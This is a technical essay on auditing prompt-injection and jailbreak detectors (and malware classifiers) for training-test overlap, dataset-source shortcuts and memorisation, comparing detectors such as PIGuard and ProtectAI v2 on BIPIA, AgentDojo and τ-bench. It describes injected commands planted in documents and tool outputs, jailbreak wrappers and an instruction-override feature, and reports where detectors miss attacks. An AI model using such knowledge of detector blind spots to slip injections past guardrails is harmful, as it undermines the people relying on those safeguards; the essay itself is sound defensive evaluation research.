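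A shared run of seven words may only be a common way to begin a request. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared the training data of a guardrail for AI agents with two benchmarks and also found that short runs overlapped because of common English words and generic task terms, but no run of ten words did. Embeddings can match requests that share hardly any words, such as "Give me some ideas for a healthy breakfast" and "What should I eat in the morning to stay fit?" Both are ordinary requests, which may be why such matches were most common among the benign datasets. An embedding search in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) likewise found exact copies across datasets only among benign prompts.

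The 13-gram measure also can't detect copies of prompts shorter than 13 words, because they contain no run of 13 words to match. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses runs of eight tokens and adds a check for exact copies of anything shorter. Its eight-token test still matched some short harmful prompts to harmless ones.

### What the ESLD audit left out

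*ESLD* accepted a dataset only if at most 5% of its prompts matched on 13-grams and at most 5% had a neighbour in embedding space with a similarity of 0.85 or above. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, had few 13-gram matches, but about 15% of its prompts were close paraphrases of prompts in other datasets, as were about 10% of HarmBench's. Three benign datasets (OpenOrca, Safeguard and the benign part of Deepset) failed on word overlap because they contain templated instructions. Either measure alone would have let some of these datasets through. The paper also excluded WildJailbreak, which it calls borderline at about 3.5%, although that is below the limit. It doesn't give the figure that would explain the exclusion.

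The table therefore shows only the datasets that passed, and is little evidence of how much prompt datasets usually overlap. The audit also didn't look for repeats within a dataset. Such repeats can't leak into training when the whole dataset is left out, but a test with many near-copies covers fewer kinds of attack than its size suggests.

The audit also didn't cover the guard models' own training data, even though the small classifier relies on their hidden states. According to the paper, WildGuard's developers had trained it on data closely related to the direct-attack tests. On those tests, WildGuard's own verdict beat the new classifier, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 against 0.77. In the other seven comparisons, the guard's verdict did not beat the classifier.

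The overlap figure can vary widely even for one dataset. Dolly's rate at 0.70 was 3.33% in the direct-attack pool but 0.40% in the indirect-attack pool, although both pools list the same four benign datasets. The published percentages are consistent with samples of 1,500 and 1,000 Dolly prompts, respectively. A smaller index would produce fewer matches, but that alone seems unlikely to explain an eightfold difference, so the samples may also have differed in content.

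All four indirect-attack datasets, including BIPIA, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, scored zero on every measure. That result may depend on which attack texts the audit included, because Liu lists a template called "injecagent" among AgentDojo's attacks.

### Translations and reused wrappers

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* searched its detector's training data for text from its benchmarks. Besides the 21.3% overlap with Aegis-2.0, it found overlaps of 27.1% with a set of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, 10.0% with the attack part of the S-Eval benchmark and 3.2% with ToxicChat. The paper also tested the search by adding benchmark prompts to the training data. The search found all of each prompt's word sequences, and still found at least 70% when a fifth of the prompt was cut first.

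An English translation of the same 4,417 injections had an overlap of only 0.07%. The search compares words within one language, so it couldn't match the translation to its Russian original, though a multilingual encoder might have. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that paraphrasing causes the same problem, and cites an experiment in which training on reworded benchmark questions raised a mid-sized model's scores to the level of GPT-4.

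The detector caught 99.9% of the Russian injections and 88% of the English ones. The Russian training copies may not explain this gap, because Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a detector from another developer, had a larger gap on the same sets, at 89.4% and 73%. The Russian version may be easier to recognise. Removing the copies couldn't show whether they contributed to the gap, because the detector missed only four Russian injections and its score could barely change.

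In S-Eval, all the overlap came from one category of jailbreaks, whose public wrappers (the text placed around a harmful request to make a model comply) appear word for word in the training data. The detector caught 99.6% of this category. When the developers removed it, recall on the whole set fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. Part of that drop may reflect the change in the mix of attacks, since the removed category was easy to detect.

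### How a long document hides a repeated attack

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (October 2026) describes a detector for indirect injections. The same generator produced the detector's training and test data. To look for near-copies, the paper compared each of 311 malicious test documents with the training documents that contained the same type of attack. It measured the overlap between two documents as the number of four-word sequences in both, divided by the number in at least one.

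The median overlap with the closest training document was 0.048. No pair reached 0.5, so the paper counts no near-duplicates. But the closest pair, at 0.39, was the "DevMode" pair described earlier, in which two unrelated documents contained the same command.

Two documents can contain the same attack and still have a low overlap. Suppose an attacker puts the same 20-word command into two unrelated documents, making each 200 words long. The command contains 17 four-word sequences and each document contains 197, so the overlap is 17 / (197 + 197 − 17) = 0.045, close to the median in the study. Two documents of equal length would have to share two-thirds of their sequences to reach 0.5. The published figures rule out copies of whole documents, but the typical test document could still contain an attack that the detector had trained on.

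An embedding of the whole document has the same weakness, because the command is only a tenth of the text. If the auditor searches for the command by itself, all 17 sequences will match. If the auditor doesn't know where the command is, they can cut the documents into short overlapping windows, as in the earlier check on benchmark questions. *StepGuard* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents, searches for the nearest neighbours of user instructions and tool descriptions both separately and together.

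Developers who generate their own data can avoid the search by recording which template produced each attack and keeping every use of a template on one side of the split. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* does something similar with human-written jailbreaks. It removes every prompt that shares a template with one that matches the training data, which eliminates 18 of 114 templates.

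Although commands are repeated, the detector must use some of the text around them. The same study tested it on 120 pairs of documents in which the same sentence was harmless in one document and an attack in the other. A detector that reacted only to the sentence would label both documents the same way and never get both right. This detector got both right in 75% of the pairs, compared with 17.5% for a keyword filter. However, it may have learned how this particular generator writes malicious documents.

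### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

Liu related overlap to performance. AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, both supply the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model to collect harmless tool outputs, then planted attacks in the data, ran the calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. An earlier method searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo breaks long text across lines, so every output with one of the attack templates was labelled harmless.

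The attacks on τ-bench came from InjecAgent, and Liu put them into product names, which a seller on a marketplace could control. These are the shares of attacks that six of the detectors caught with the false-positive rate held at 1%:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
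| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Across all fifteen detectors, rank on BIPIA did not predict rank on AgentDojo. The rank correlation was 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench ranks was 0.28, which was not statistically significant.

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Its low score on the benchmark reflects how highly it rated many of those harmless outputs. With the threshold raised to allow only 1% false alarms, it missed almost all the attacks. An auditor should therefore look at the neighbours of those harmless outputs as well as those of the missed attacks. Formatting caused some of the false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from the outputs, false alarms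 at the default threshold fell to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught 74.3% of the attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, though, it caught only 3%.

### Why matching attack strings gives the wrong answer

Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of each harmless BIPIA text. Matches had to be exact except for spacing and capitalization. The search didn't use embeddings, so it would have missed paraphrases.

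The 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data were full emails, tables and code answers, with and without attacks. BIPIA splits its attacks into training and test halves. The search found 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks in the training half, but none of the 125 attacks in the test half. It also found 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails and 22% of its harmless code texts.

PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in the test half, whose attack strings it had never seen, and 97.9% across both halves. Seeing the exact attacks therefore added little. Liu attributes this to both halves coming from the same generator and BIPIA inserting them into the same kinds of text. A shared origin is easy to overlook in other evaluations too. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes its test prompts as distinct from its training data, but they come from the same collection as its training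 jailbreaks.

PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only in short prompts that paired each attack with a generic task. When the attacks appeared inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those whose text was in its training data and 55.8% of the others.

An audit that matched only attack strings would have misjudged both benchmarks. It would have classed BIPIA's test half as new because none of its attacks appear in the training data, although PIGuard had trained on very similar inputs. It would have flagged InjecAgent as 85% contaminated, although PIGuard did no better on the attacks it had seen than on the rest.

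The InjecAgent comparison is suggestive but small. Only nine attacks were unseen, and judging from the published percentages, they appeared in about 90 of the 584 injected outputs. Even if those outputs were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points, so having seen the attacks could still help modestly. The nine unseen attacks may also have been easier to detect than the other 53.

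A better audit would search once with the whole input as the detector receives it and once with the attack text alone. On BIPIA, the whole-input search would probably find training emails of the same kind, or even the same email with a different attack. Comparing PIGuard's results on emails with its results on tables could show whether the copied emails matter, because only 0.3% of BIPIA's harmless tables appear in the training data. Liu breaks the results down by type of attack instead.

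Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. The results for Horizon-Labs support this. Liu searched five of its public training datasets and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks. But its developers had trained it on injections planted in documents and tool outputs, and it did best on both agent benchmarks. Sheltron and Prompt Guard 2 fit the conclusion less well. Sheltron also trained on agent-style inputs but caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% although its model card mentions no such training. The form of the inputs plausibly explains part of the pattern, but only two detectors' training data is open to inspection.

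### Did ProtectAI v2 memorise its data?

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) claim in *GuardNet* to have found evidence of memorisation in ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector. It had an F1 of 1.000 on their own test, which they say overlaps with public data, and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, which they describe as unseen. They conclude that it completely failed to generalise to newer attacks.

But they didn't search the detector's training data. A language model wrote the 50 examples in their own test, and they declare a possible overlap because it may have reproduced well-known attacks. A perfect score on 50 examples isn't very surprising anyway. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports 95.25% accuracy on 20,000 prompts from datasets that the detector hadn't trained on. A detector with that accuracy would get all 50 right about 9% of the time if the examples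 were independent (0.9525⁵⁰), and more often if they were easy.

A mismatch between the detector and the dataset explains the zero more simply than memorisation does. JailbreakBench describes its JBB-Behaviors dataset as a list of harmful goals for testing whether jailbreaks work. Its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists 100 harmful behaviours and 100 benign ones, which matches the 200 examples in the *GuardNet* test. Each harmful goal is a plain request. It doesn't try to override a developer's instructions, so it isn't a prompt injection, and it doesn't yet contain a jailbreak. Protect AI also states that the detector "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The detector flagged none of the harmful requests and about 1% of the benign ones, as one would expect from an injection detector tested on requests that contain no injections.

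Some of the requests come from AdvBench, which dates from 2023, before ProtectAI v2 came out in 2024. Without searching the detector's training data, nobody can tell whether it included these requests.

Neves and colleagues also misreport the score. They describe 0.000 as the highest F1 at any threshold, but a detector that flags everything on a balanced test has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. The true maximum must be at least that high, so their search over thresholds was incomplete. The detector's AUC of 0.600 shows that it ranked harmful requests slightly above benign ones. *GuardNet*'s own F1 of 0.714 is only 0.047 above the flag-everything baseline, and it came with false alarms on 53% of the benign requests.

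ProtectAI v2 has done much better on some new injections. It caught 88.8% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 7%, on the synthetic documents from the October 2026 study with the "DevMode" pair. Some of those attacks may resemble public ones it had trained on, but it probably wouldn't have caught so many if it couldn't generalise at all. Its results in Liu's comparison show real weaknesses, but they don't show that it memorised anything, since a detector can also do badly because its training data lacked a certain kind of input.

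Other papers interpret similar drops in different ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) treats a 57.2% fall in performance on new prompts as a sign of possible contamination. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that the injection detector DataSentinel caught only 38.3% of attempts to extract a hidden system prompt, and attributes this to a mismatch between the detector's task and the test.

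A nearest-neighbour search could help decide between these explanations for ProtectAI v2. Protect AI names seven of the 22 public datasets it trained on, including Salad-Data, a collection of harmful questions. If the closest training examples to the JBB-Behaviors requests are harmful questions labelled "benign" because they contain no injection, the developers taught the detector to let such requests through. One could test the memorisation claim by searching the same datasets for close copies of the 50 examples, then writing new injections that have no close copies there and checking whether the detector still catches them.

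## Can neighbours show that a classifier recognises the dataset instead of the attack?

Neighbours can suggest that a classifier recognises the dataset instead of the attack, but they can't confirm it. They show whether samples from one source lie close together in an embedding space. An auditor has to test the classifier on a source its developers kept out of training to find out how well it works on unfamiliar sources.

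A near-copy in the training set helps a classifier with one test sample, but a source shortcut can help it with a whole dataset, even if the samples share little beyond their format. Every prompt in LLMail, a dataset of attacks hidden in emails, starts with "Subject". If developers combined it with a set of harmless general-knowledge questions, a classifier could get every prompt right by looking for that word. A random split wouldn't reveal this, because the test prompts would come from the same two datasets.

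In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) created similar conditions. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven language models, meaning the numbers a model's layers compute for a prompt. Each training set combined one malicious dataset with one benign dataset. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on a random split but caught only 0.4% to 43.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, which they hadn't trained on. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases also scored above 95% on most of the random splits.

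### Apps from different markets

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) describes training data whose benign files came from a clean installation of Windows with a few common applications. A detector trained on this data learned to recognise whether a file came from Microsoft instead of whether it was benign.

Android datasets can easily end up with the mix described earlier, benign apps from one market and malware from others. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp and colleagues examined AndroZoo, a large collection of apps from many markets. About 80% of randomly chosen apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus products flag as malware come from Chinese markets.

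Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, then replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% with one set of features and from 88.3% to 73.4% with another. The address play.google.com was also among the five strongest signs of a benign app, which is more direct evidence of a shortcut than the drop in recall, because malware on Google Play could be harder to detect.

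Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, tested five detectors on apps from Google Play and from a group of other markets. In some of the tests, one side supplied all the benign apps and the other all the malware:

| Training apps | Test apps | F1 of the five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes from one side | Both classes from the same side | 0.51–0.84 |
| Both classes from one side | Both classes from the other side | 0.23–0.42 |
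| Each class from a different side | The same arrangement | 0.63–0.94 |
| Each class from a different side | The arrangement reversed | 0.06–0.14 |

The second row shows that differences between the markets' apps hurt the detectors even when each side supplies both classes. The scores in the last row are much lower still, as we would expect if the detectors label apps by their market. Chow and colleagues recommend drawing benign and malicious apps from the same mix of markets.

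### How to measure source purity

In the earlier example of a flagged app, source purity was the share of neighbours from their most common source. If the index contains the query's own source, the auditor can instead use the share of neighbours from the query's source.

As a baseline, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *FiSeR*, give a formula for the average purity to expect if the sources mixed at random:

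expected purity = Σ *n*ₛ(*n*ₛ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *n*ₛ is the number of samples from source *s*, and *n* is the total. Suppose three datasets contribute 500, 300 and 200 prompts. The expected purity is (500×499 + 300×299 + 200×199) / (1,000×999) ≈ 0.38. Zhang and colleagues then rescale the measured purity so that 0 means random mixing and 1 means that every neighbour comes from the sample's own source:

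adjusted purity = (measured purity − expected purity) / (1 − expected purity)

A measured purity of 0.90 would give (0.90 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.84.

*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the purity measure to a test that Schilling published in 1986 for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. To see how much purity varies by chance, an auditor can keep the list of neighbours fixed and shuffle the source names many times, as *Permutation tests in the two-sample problem for functional data* (2016) describes.

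Random mixing is usually the wrong comparison for a security classifier. Suppose there are four datasets of 250 prompts each, two entirely malicious and two entirely benign. A classifier separates the labels perfectly but doesn't separate the two malicious datasets from each other, or the two benign ones. All of a prompt's neighbours will share its label, and about half will come from its own dataset, giving a purity of about 0.50. That is twice the 0.25 expected from random mixing, although the classifier has learned nothing about sources beyond the label.

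Calculating purity separately for malicious and benign samples avoids this problem. Biologists do something similar when they combine cell data from several laboratories. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* tests for laboratory effects separately within each cell type, so that differences between cell types don't count as differences between laboratories. Separate calculations can't help if all the malicious samples come from one source and all the benign ones from another, because the label then determines the source.

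### Why high purity is a warning and not proof

Samples from one source may lie close together because they contain the same kind of attack. All the attacks in Mosscap, for example, try to extract a password from a language model. A classifier that recognised this kind of attack perfectly could still place them close together.

High purity can even accompany better performance on new data. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector of AI-generated images to keep images from the same generator together. On four other collections, its AUC averaged 10.22 points higher than an established detector's. The "sources" in their study are image generators, which are more like malware families than datasets.

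Datasets are also easy to tell apart in general. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a neural network identified with 84.7% accuracy which of three large image collections a picture came from, compared with 33% for guessing. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) attributes such results to traces of image resolution, not to what the pictures show. An embedding may contain traces like these even if the classifier's decisions don't depend on them.

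Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, predict the label from the source alone, a check that needs no embedding. They had trained a neural network to distinguish mice with a mutation from control mice, using skull scans from 23 studies. The network was right 87.2% of the time on a balanced test set. A classifier given only the name of the study scored 87.4%.

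A network that recognised mutations could score just as well, so this doesn't prove that the network recognised the studies. The controls from studies that also supplied mutants were more informative. The network wrongly flagged 68% of them, compared with 4% of the controls from studies that supplied no mutants.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Max Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* is the most detailed study of this problem in prompt classifiers. Its benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information, while the benign prompts include ordinary emails and questions. For most tests, Fomin merged one small dataset into another, Mosscap. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign and six are mixed.

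The main classifier is a linear one. It multiplies each activation from the last layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B by a learned weight, and adds up the results. Fomin evaluated it in two ways:

- Five-fold cross-validation divides all the prompts at random into five parts. The classifier trains on four parts and is scored on the fifth, until each part has had its turn.
- Leave-one-dataset-out trains the classifier on every dataset but one and scores it on the dataset left out, until each dataset has had its turn.

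AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out. With three other language models, it was at least 0.998 in cross-validation and between 0.829 and 0.920 with leave-one-dataset-out. Six datasets have an official test set, which allows a comparison of accuracy on each:

| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
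| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts from each dataset, so small differences mean little.

A classifier could also score well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Based on the published size and malicious share of each dataset, it would be right about 90% of the time if it always chose the more common label in the prompt's dataset. If it used the dataset's malicious share as its score, its AUC would be about 0.97. The AUC of 0.996 from cross-validation should therefore be compared with 0.97, not with the 0.5 of random guessing.

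The datasets were easy to recognise. A second classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the same activations, and with 96.6% accuracy from features that a separate network had extracted from an earlier layer. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

The average similarity between activations was 0.751 within datasets and 0.662 across them, compared with 0.635 and 0.545 for text embeddings. The differences are practically equal (0.089 and 0.090), although Fomin calls the one for activations larger. Much of the grouping may therefore come from the texts themselves. Because these similarities are averaged over pairs of prompts, they don't show how many of a prompt's nearest neighbours come from its own dataset. They also describe the information the linear classifier received, but not which of it the classifier used, since that depends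 on its weights.

### Does the gap come from source shortcuts?

Recognising the source can't be the whole explanation. The largest drop was on Jayavibhav, where half of the prompts are malicious, so knowing the source doesn't help predict a prompt's label. Across five of the mixed datasets, the average gap was 12.5 points. The classifier may have learned what attacks look like in each dataset, or shortcuts it learned from the other datasets may have caused errors.

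Leaving out a dataset can also remove a whole kind of attack from training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the classifier detected 71.1% of their harmful requests, but when he left out both, it detected 44.6%. A similar dataset left in training can therefore hide a weakness. Leaving out a dataset unlike the others may cause a large drop in detection even if the classifier used no shortcut.

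A test that leaves one source out of training may be impossible for a classifier that names the attack type. Schuler and Schuler point out that if a label occurs in only one source, leaving out that source removes every training example of that label.

The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. Those scores may not be comparable, because the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Some of the drop could come from this mismatch rather than poor ranking within each dataset. But AUC within the mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard, so the classifier did rank prompts badly in at least one.

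### Why a duplicate search would have missed the problem

Fomin's embedding search across datasets, mentioned earlier, found 10.5% exact duplicates, all of them harmless texts such as common instructions and email headers.

Accuracy on Mosscap, which contains only attacks, fell by 20 points when Fomin left it out of the training set. An auditor who had looked only for duplicates might have missed this and concluded that the attack results were sound. Deleting the duplicates wouldn't have closed the gap and might have widened it. If a prompt occurs in two datasets, leaving out one of them still leaves a copy in the training set, which inflates the leave-one-dataset-out score.

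Near-copies within a dataset can also matter, but Fomin's search couldn't find them because it compared different datasets. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when the developers withheld three types of attack from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Both the shared openings and the familiar attack types may have contributed to the perfect score.

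Removing exact copies isn't enough to rule out dataset recognition. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) combined nine sources of jailbreaks and split them at random, using hashes to confirm that no text was in both the training and test sets. On that split, their best word-based classifier matched much larger models. But when they trained on four sources and tested on the other five, every word-based classifier had an F1 below 0.43. Flagging every prompt would have given about 0.98, because 97% of the test prompts were malicious.

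Source shortcuts may explain only part of this failure, because the test task differed somewhat from the training task. The five test sources include AdvBench, HarmBench and JBB-Behaviors, which consist largely of plain harmful requests, while many training prompts wrap a jailbreak around the request.

An evaluation can address both problems by removing duplicates across datasets and then leaving out one dataset at a time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation called Gate AI that does this while keeping the false-positive rate low.

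### Which features depend on one dataset?

Fomin next looked for individual features that might act as shortcuts. He used a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role play. A linear classifier then gives each feature *j* a weight *w*ⱼ. Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset *i* in turn and measured how much of the weight remained in the worst case, which he calls the feature's retention:

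*r*ⱼ = min over *i* of [*w*ⱼ (without dataset *i*) / *w*ⱼ]

Here is an invented example with three datasets:

| Feature | Weight with all datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6/2.0 = 0.8 |
| Email subject line | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.2/2.0 = 0.1 |

The first feature keeps most of its weight whichever dataset is left out. The second loses nearly all its weight without dataset B, so it mattered mainly because of B. A negative ratio would mean the feature had switched from a sign of an attack to a sign of a harmless prompt, or the other way round.

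Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights in each model, 28% were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. Llama's share rose from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moved from 0.3 to 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so simply comparing the two classes would have made them look useful.

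Some of these features may not deserve to be called shortcuts. Low retention shows that a feature's weight depends on one dataset, but that dataset may contain most of the examples of a real type of attack. Mosscap accounted for six of the shortcuts, more than any other dataset. A feature that detects requests for a password could lose its weight without Mosscap and still be a sound sign of an attack.

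Deleting the 14 features only lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The test doesn't rule this out either, because the sparse autoencoder produces 131,072 features, and others may carry the same information as the deleted ones. The average also leaves out the datasets with only one label, which accounted for most of the shortcuts.

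In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent and by 1.75 points overall. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps identify attacks, so removing it can make detection worse.

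A list of neighbours can suggest that a classifier relies on a shortcut, but changing the prompts gives more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful part of each request but keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Their classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When the language model also changed the phrasing, the classifiers they retested correctly accepted 83% to 100%, so the original phrasing had evidently caused most of the false alarms.

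## Does a close training example prove that the classifier memorised it?

No. A detector might classify a sample correctly even without a near-copy in its training set, so it helps to separate three claims:

- **A similar example exists in the training set.** A search on raw features or with a separate encoder can show this.
- **The classifier treats the two alike.** A search in the classifier's own embedding space can show this.
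- **The prediction depends on that example.** To show this, somebody has to change the training data and train the classifier again.

A close training example does not prove that the classifier memorised it. PIGuard, for instance, was no better at detecting the InjecAgent attacks in its training data than the ones that were not in it.

### Leaving one example out

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation by comparing classifiers trained with and without an example:

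memorisation = P(match | trained with the example) − P(match | trained without it)

A match means that the classifier gives the example its recorded label, even if that label is wrong. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, such as random starting values for the parameters. Feldman would call a label memorised if the difference exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, made the same comparison for a test sample:

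influence = P(test sample correct | trained with the example) − P(test sample correct | trained without it)

Suppose a team trains 100 detectors with a certain malicious app in the training set and 100 without it. Two malicious test apps both have a cosine similarity of 0.97 to that app. In this invented example, the detectors flag the apps this often:

| App | Trained with the example | Trained without it | Difference |
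|---|---|---|---|
| The training app itself | 98 of 100 | 35 of 100 | Memorisation 0.63 |
| Test app A | 94 of 100 | 50 of 100 | Influence 0.44 |
| Test app B | 97 of 100 | 96 of 100 | Influence 0.01 |

The detectors memorised the training app, and this helped them catch test app A. Test app B is just as close to the training app, but the detectors would nearly always have caught it without training on that app.

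Doing this for each of 50,000 training examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained up to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70% of the data. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 were trained on any given example and about 1,200 were not, so the same networks could be used for every comparison.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. When they retrained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. A single training example can therefore strongly affect a particular prediction.

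Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But an auditor starts with a near-duplicate and wants to know its influence, and this result doesn't show how many near-duplicates have little or none.

### Why retraining the last layer is not enough

Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that made training 720 times faster. They trained one network on all the data, kept its embeddings, and retrained only the final layer on random subsets. They found 38 training images with a memorisation above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The original network had already placed the memorised images near others of their class, so a new final layer could classify them without having trained on them.

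Deleting a neighbour from the index, or retraining only the last layer without it, doesn't remove the neighbour's effect on the embedding space. Retraining only the last layer is enough if the developers themselves trained only that layer on top of a fixed language model, as Fomin did with the linear prompt classifier. Even then, it can't remove the effect of any example in the language model's own training data.

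### When memorising is useful

Memorisation isn't always a fault. Feldman considers data made up of many kinds of example, most of them rare. If the training set contains one example of a rare kind, the classifier may have to memorise its label to recognise others of that kind. There is no way to tell during training whether more will turn up or the example is a one-off.

Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 kinds of example, where the frequency of the *i*-th most common kind is proportional to 1/*i*. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples would be the only one of their kind. A method that failed to fit those one-off examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

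Malware is distributed similarly, with a few huge families and thousands of small ones. A detector that memorises the only training sample of a small family may catch that family's next version. This makes memorisation useful, but it isn't evidence that the detector can recognise unrelated malware.

### One copy may not matter when the family does

Leave-one-out tests have a blind spot for near-duplicate families. Suppose the training set contains five rebuilds of an app, and the test sample is a sixth:

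| Rebuilds in the training set | Detectors that catch the sixth |
|---|---|
| 5 | 96% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 0 | 41% |

Removing any one rebuild causes a drop of 1 point, so each has an influence of only 0.01, but removing all five causes a drop of 55 points. The prediction depends heavily on having at least some of the rebuilds, though a leave-one-out test would suggest that it doesn't depend on any of them.

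Liu, Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the Android study, measured this effect in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (September 2026). Membership inference means using a model's output to work out whether a particular record was in its training set. The group trained many networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and independently varied whether an image was in the training set and whether transformed versions of it were.

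They report an "advantage", which is 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. As the number of transformed versions grew from 1 to 16, the advantage for detecting the exact image, with its family present either way, fell from 0.09 to 0.01 (AUC from about 0.55 to 0.51). The advantage for detecting the family, with the exact image absent, rose from 0.12 to 0.48 (AUC from 0.56 to 0.74).

Adding other images of the same class barely changed how detectable the exact image was, so the copied content was the cause, not the extra data. Near-copies with the wrong label made the exact image easier to detect and lowered accuracy on it. If this also holds for security data, a single example may matter most when its near-copies have the opposite label, as can happen with vulnerable functions and their corrected versions.

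### Why each extra copy adds less

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple mathematical model. Without any copies, a classifier gives a sample some background score. Each copy in training moves the score towards the correct label, and *n* copies cover this share of the distance:

share covered = *n* / (*n* + λ)

They estimated λ at about 3.5 from their image experiments, although the fit was only moderate. With that value, the first copy covers 1/4.5, or 22%, of the distance. Eight copies cover 70% and nine cover 72%, so removing one of nine reduces the distance covered by about 2 percentage points, while removing all nine reduces it by 72. The formula is exact in their model only for identical copies, and near-copies have a smaller effect.

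The result also depends on what the model learns to do. In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained either to classify news items or to predict their text. When the training set contained paraphrases of an item, the AUC for detecting the exact item was 0.53 for classification and 1.00 for text prediction. Most security classifiers are closer to the classification case, but a guardrail that learns to write out its verdict and reasons may behave more like the text predictor.

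The model's confidence alone doesn't prove memorisation either, because a near-copy in the training set can also make it high. In a test on news articles, researchers set a confidence threshold meant to wrongly identify 1% of absent articles as training data. It wrongly identified 99.7% of the absent articles that had a near-copy in the training set. High confidence was good evidence that the model had seen some member of an article's family, but poor evidence of which one.

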